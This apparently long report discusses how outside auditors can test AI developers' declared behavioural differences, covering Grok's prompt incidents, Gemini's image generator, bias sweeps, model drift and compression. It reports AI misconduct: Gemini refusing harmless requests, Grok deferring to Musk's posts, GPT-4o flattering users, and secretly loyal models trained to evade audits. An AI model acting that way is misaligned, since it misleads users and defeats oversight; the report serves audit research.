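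On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Chan attributes this to an unauthorised change as well, but xAI said that an update to code that ran before the model had accidentally restored some old instructions. The instructions were not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and repeating the test, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

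Each of these cases began with words that a person wrote, so none was a learned bias in the ordinary sense. But xAI may not have decided on any of them. In February and May, someone made a deliberate choice that the company disowned. In July, instructions that someone had once chosen came back into use without anyone deciding to restore them.

An auditor needs a rule for such cases that doesn't depend on how embarrassed the company is. A sensible starting point is to treat anyone the developer allows to change the live system as acting for the developer. The February and May changes would then be "deliberate but undeclared", with a note that the company denies having approved them. Dated approval records could support the denial, but a statement written after the scandal has the same weakness as a declaration written after an audit. The July behaviour is better described as a software fault.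 How long the developer leaves a change in place also matters. If xAI had discovered the May instruction and kept it for a month, it would matter much less who first typed it.

Later that July, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering when users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects. This behaviour was probably learned. xAI explained that the model, after reasoning that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk might have said. An outsider comparing Grok's answers with Musk's views could easily have concluded that xAI had designed Grok to agree with him. xAI responded by changing the system prompt.

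The last declaration field, which gives the version and responsible person, would have helped most. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see changes. Published prompts would probably have exposed the February line quickly, but they would not have been enough in July, because the extra instructions came from other code. An auditor would then have needed a record of the complete text that reached the model, with the author and approver of each part. Sending Grok a fixed set of harmless questions every hour would have revealed the May change within an hour or so, since Grok was raising South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects.

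### Gemini's image generator, February 2024

The oldest case, Google's Gemini image generator, is also the clearest, because Google explained what it had intended and where its rule went wrong. In February 2024, users asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, America's founding fathers and medieval popes, and received images that included Black and Asian people. Others reported that Gemini would not generate images of White people. Some concluded that Google wanted to rewrite history. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

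Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation the next day. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a historical setting. Raghavan also said that the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

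If this account is right, the variety in ordinary scenes was a designed difference, the variety in historical scenes was an unintended side effect, and the refusals happened because the model was more cautious than Google intended. The developer gave this account after the event, so it deserves some scepticism. But Google admitted to an intention that its critics disliked, and it had no obvious reason to want Black soldiers in the army of Nazi Germany. It is also unclear from Raghavan's word "tuning" which layer was responsible. Google might have trained the image model differently or added words to users' requests before the model received them.

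Google had not published the rule in this form before the launch. If it had, an auditor could have taken the tests almost directly from Raghavan's explanation: ordinary scenes with no ethnicity given, the same scenes with a Black or a White person specified, and historical scenes. The ethnicity of the people shown should vary only in the first group. The tests would not have needed many prompts. If one historical image in five had been wrong, the chance of 20 historical requests all looking right would have been about 1%. The spillover field would have been useful even before testing, because whoever filled it in would have had to list the requests that the rule must not affect.

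## How to check that the declaration is complete and current

If a developer leaves a difference out of its declaration, either because nobody noticed it or to hide it, auditors have nothing to test. Even a complete declaration can go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their systems after an audit.

### Sweeping over names

Auditors can look for unlisted differences by keeping a text fixed and swapping in hundreds of names. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did this with 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences with enough evidence to settle the answer whichever name was used. For example, if X's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", X is not credible, whether X is Sweden or Algeria. The researchers used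 16 open-weight models, three languages and four versions of the instructions, and collected about 1.9 billion data points.

They converted each answer into a number, s, which is higher for more favourable labels, and compared each name with all the others in the same sentence:

bias = (s for this name − average s for all names) / standard deviation of s across names

They then averaged this over the sentences. Left and centre politicians scored 0.040 on average, and right and far-right politicians −0.052. Western industrialised countries scored 0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Averages across tasks can hide large differences between the tasks. Israel scored +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on a fourth, which asked whether a country had broken international law.

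Because the score is relative, some names will score below zero even if the model treats everyone almost alike. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in sentences where the name hardly matters. For these reasons, an auditor should also report how often changing the name changes the label.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, shrank the average bias from 0.432 to 0.346 without reversing its direction. The paper also reports these two figures as the variation between languages, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Still, a developer could sweep its pretrained model first, where the gaps are probably larger and easier to detect, and then check the largest ones in the released model. It would also have to sweep the released model, because post-training can add new differences, such as refusals.

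Elbouanani and colleagues left out closed models because testing them at this scale would have cost too much, and they tested only classification, not open-ended answers. An auditor of a commercial chatbot can run a smaller version with 50 names, four tasks and 200 sentences per task, which would take 40,000 requests.

### Features and activities that nobody thought to list

A sweep over names misses differences triggered by anything else. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other triggers. A model read 30 applications for a job, a loan or a university place and suggested features that might affect the decision. Their program then added and removed each feature in 766 to 2,500 applications, and tested whether the decisions that changed mostly changed in the same direction. It corrected for the number of features tested and dropped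 unpromising ones early, which saved about a third of the requests.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The researchers who found this were looking for influences that models do not disclose, so they discarded any feature that a model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped decisions. An auditor checking a declaration should keep those features. Six of the seven models reacted to Spanish ability in hiring and openly cited it, but such a difference can still be missing from the declaration.

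Most auditors also look first at jobs and loans. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, started instead from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices and then played 20 invented people from each group. The researchers kept cases where the groups' choices differed significantly, unless the wording revealed the characteristic.

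The researchers ended up with 506 cases across all 17 areas of daily life. In one case, only 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with all of the other characters. When the researchers reran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time.

This doesn't mean that 63% of everyday decisions are biased. The program could rewrite an unsuccessful situation up to three times, and the researchers did not correct for the extra attempts. With four attempts at the 5% level, chance could produce a significant result in up to 19% of pairings, or about 150 cases. The agreement between models suggests that far fewer results were due to chance. A more basic limitation is that the model was playing these people rather than serving them. An auditor can adapt a case to test how an agent treats users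 by giving it two user profiles that differ only in politics, asking it to deal with the census, and recording whether it chooses the paper form for the conservative.

Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved a review. Across 8,010 choices, they favoured high-stakes cases and cases in which every member of a group behaved identically. But people who saw the same pair chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, and some accepted stereotypes because they seemed realistic. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren at a stranger, one participant objected and another thought it fitting. A developer can use such a panel to decide what to investigate first, but shouldn't dismiss a difference because the panel found it believable.

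No search can prove that a declaration is complete, but two searches can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one team finds 40 unlisted differences, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it found half of everything, there are 60 unlisted differences in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every difference is equally easy to find. Teams with similar methods will overlap more, which makes the estimate too low, and deliberately hidden differences are harder to find.

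### Hidden loyalties

A model's loyalty to a particular person or organisation is the hardest difference to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. If a developer stated openly in the spec that its model favours the developer's products, customers could object or go elsewhere, which they can't do if they don't know about the loyalty.

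A model can follow its published spec and still have such a loyalty, which, as Chan notes, a developer is unlikely to publish. Specs also leave many choices to the model. Suppose five accounting packages would suit a small business equally well, and the model always recommends the one made by the company it is loyal to. Each answer is accurate and helpful, so a grader who checks answers against the spec one at a time would pass them all. The favouritism appears only when someone compares many answers. A loyal model might also behave normally unless its beneficiary has something to gain, and tests written to cover the spec may never include such a case.

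*A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests testing a list of possible beneficiaries in situations where their interests are at stake, alongside matched controls. The crossed design suits this well. An auditor could choose two similar cloud companies, ask the model to summarise each one's history, and then have it judge the same customer complaints against each. If the summaries are equally favourable but the model sides with the first company in 70% of complaints and with the second in 50%, the interaction is 20 points. An ordinary bias towards a famous name would probably show up in the summaries too.

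The auditor has to guess who the beneficiary might be, and some candidates, such as a head of government, have no good match for comparison. A positive result would not prove intent either. The research agenda's definition of a secret loyalty requires somebody to have caused it deliberately, so Grok 4 had none in that sense if xAI's explanation of its searches for Elon Musk's posts is right.

When an auditor can only query a model, finding no hidden loyalty is weak evidence that none exists. The team that missed the planted objective in the 2025 auditing game had only this access, and so do most outside auditors, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. Researchers have since trained open-weight models to have loyalties that audits of this kind miss. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report which names and situations they tested,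 not that the model has no hidden loyalty.

The choice of auditor matters too. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the US bodies that could look for hidden loyalties are in the executive branch, which also buys the models and controls export licences for chips. These bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less to look for loyalty to the administration. The foundation proposes that Congress set up a separate evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office.

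### Evidence from process

Tests of outputs cannot establish that the declaration is complete and current, so an auditor also needs evidence about how the developer builds and runs the system. Some of this evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software and settings loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old report, then checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. If the settings include the system prompt, a match shows that the running prompt is the published one.

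Some business customers can already use checks like this. Cohere's *Verifying deployment* describes software on the customer's side that confirms that the hardware is genuine and that the running software matches approved values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) says that Microsoft's Azure has a service that publishes a list of approved versions of the model, the software around it and the system prompt. Chan's idea of using attestation to verify a chatbot's published prompt is still a proposal.

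To catch a fault like Grok's in July 2025, the hash would also have to cover any other code that adds instructions. If a product inserts each user's memories into the prompt, the hash can cover the template and the code that fills it in, but not every finished prompt.

A more serious limitation, which Bicakci stresses, is that attestation shows which model ran but not whether it decided well. If a developer trained a loyalty into a model and then approved it, the hashes would still match.

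Other technical schemes also have gaps. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed API responses, but acknowledges that they would not prove the absence of hidden prompts or hidden policy systems. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a receipt signed by the provider is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Hardware attestation, it adds, requires trust in the chip maker and doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips designed by Google and Amazon. A full mathematical proof of each answer would avoid the need for trust, but producing one takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the prompt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 ways of governing models in use and found commercial technology for 15 of them. However, this finding assumes that the company cooperates, and an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty cannot assume that.

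The remaining kinds of process evidence depend on people:

- **Change logs** are in use but incomplete. *Auditing a Moving Target* examined the documents of six companies and found that Anthropic had recorded Fable 5's return on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. OpenAI says only that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.
- **Incident reports** exist for some failures, such as OpenAI's account of how GPT-4o came to flatter its users. The linked record that Chan wants is still a proposal.
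- **Protection for staff** appears in Chan's article as something developers could promise, by stating when employees may blow the whistle on egregious breaches of a spec. That wording would not cover a difference on which the spec is silent. The promise should therefore extend to undeclared differences and to any breach of a pledge against hidden changes.
- **Outside access** still usually means sending requests. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would also need the weights, the training data and the decision records.

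### When the model changes after the audit

In New York City, an employer can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (November 2026) used 248,400 calls over 13 months to test whether audit results last that long. Models from five providers decided how much to invest in a startup whose founder varied only in name and university. Each run tested 216 combinations of name and university 25 times each, for 5,400 calls.

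Of the four models audited in September 2025, only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Given exactly the same prompts under the same identifier, it showed a different pattern of biases. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005. No single effect was significant after correction when the founder's name was the unit of analysis, so the evidence supports only a change in the overall pattern. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change.

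The cause is unknown. OpenAI might have changed how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the identifier. The 2025 responses include no record of which model answered, so neither possibility can be ruled out. The study's hypothesis that something had changed also took its present form only after the data were collected, so the result is less conclusive than one from a planned test.

Replacement models differed more visibly. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its newer model did so 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 with the older model to €9,403 with the newer one. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of funding amounts would have reported an improvement.

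Users may not know that a model has been replaced. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog but does not indicate it in the responses. Many models don't have a fixed version to request. Of the 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), only five offered a dated snapshot. Notice of retirement is also short. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice for models like GPT-4.1, but the company gave three.

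An auditor can watch for unannounced changes fairly cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months, comparing each model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. It identified 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and two of the providers declined to share details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model shifts the output, then repeats them at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives.

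These methods detect that something changed, but not whether the change affected anyone's treatment. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the fairness tests. The alarm threshold matters because hourly checks mean 8,760 tests a year for each endpoint. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about one.

### Compression

Developers often quantize a model before release, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If an auditor tested only the full version, the compressed one may treat users differently. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared 10 models of up to 14 billion parameters with 50 compressed versions on 13 sets of bias tests. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall score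 stayed the same. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others. Compression to 4 bits per weight caused four to six times as many changes in behaviour as compression to 8 bits.

Short tests can miss bias. Ferrara (2026) found in *QuantiBias* that compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers in multiple-choice tests, but included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers. That rate varied only between 24% and 27% across levels of compression, and the trend depended on which model judged the answers, so the result is better evidence that multiple-choice tests miss stereotypes than that heavier compression causes them.

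In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested and should state that version's precision. A label such as "4-bit" may not be enough, because such labels misstated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases Ferrara examined. An auditor should record a hash of the exact file where one is available.

### What should trigger a new declaration or audit

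The evidence on changing models suggests matching the amount of retesting to what has changed.

| Event | What the developer does | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or an old name that now leads to another model | Issues a new declaration | Repeats the full audit, including the search for unlisted differences |
| Further training of the same model | Reviews every entry | Repeats the full audit |
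| New compression or a major change in how the model runs | Adds the new configuration to each entry | Repeats the declared tests group by group, with open-ended questions |
| A new system prompt, classifier or threshold | Revises the entries it affects | Repeats the tests for those entries, including spillover |
| New rules for joining a user tier | Revises the trigger | Counts again who gets in, by group |
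| A revised spec or usage policy | Checks each entry against the new text | Compares the dated versions, and retests any entry that changed |
| A serious incident or a credible report from staff | States whether an entry covers it | Tests that difference directly |
| An alarm from monitoring, with no announced change | Explains what changed | Repeats a fixed set of core tests |
| The declaration's end date | Renews or withdraws each entry | Repeats the core tests and searches again |

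*Auditing a Moving Target* recommends tying new audits to events instead of a fixed interval. That works when a developer announces the event, but nobody announced whatever happened to GPT-4.1. The last two rows cover such cases. No study has established how long a declaration should last, but a six-month limit, as in the exploit-code entry, would at least have had auditors recheck GPT-4.1 before a year had passed.

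The auditor should keep the exact prompts, settings, scoring rules and the model name returned with each response. Otherwise, if the next audit gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the model or the test changed.
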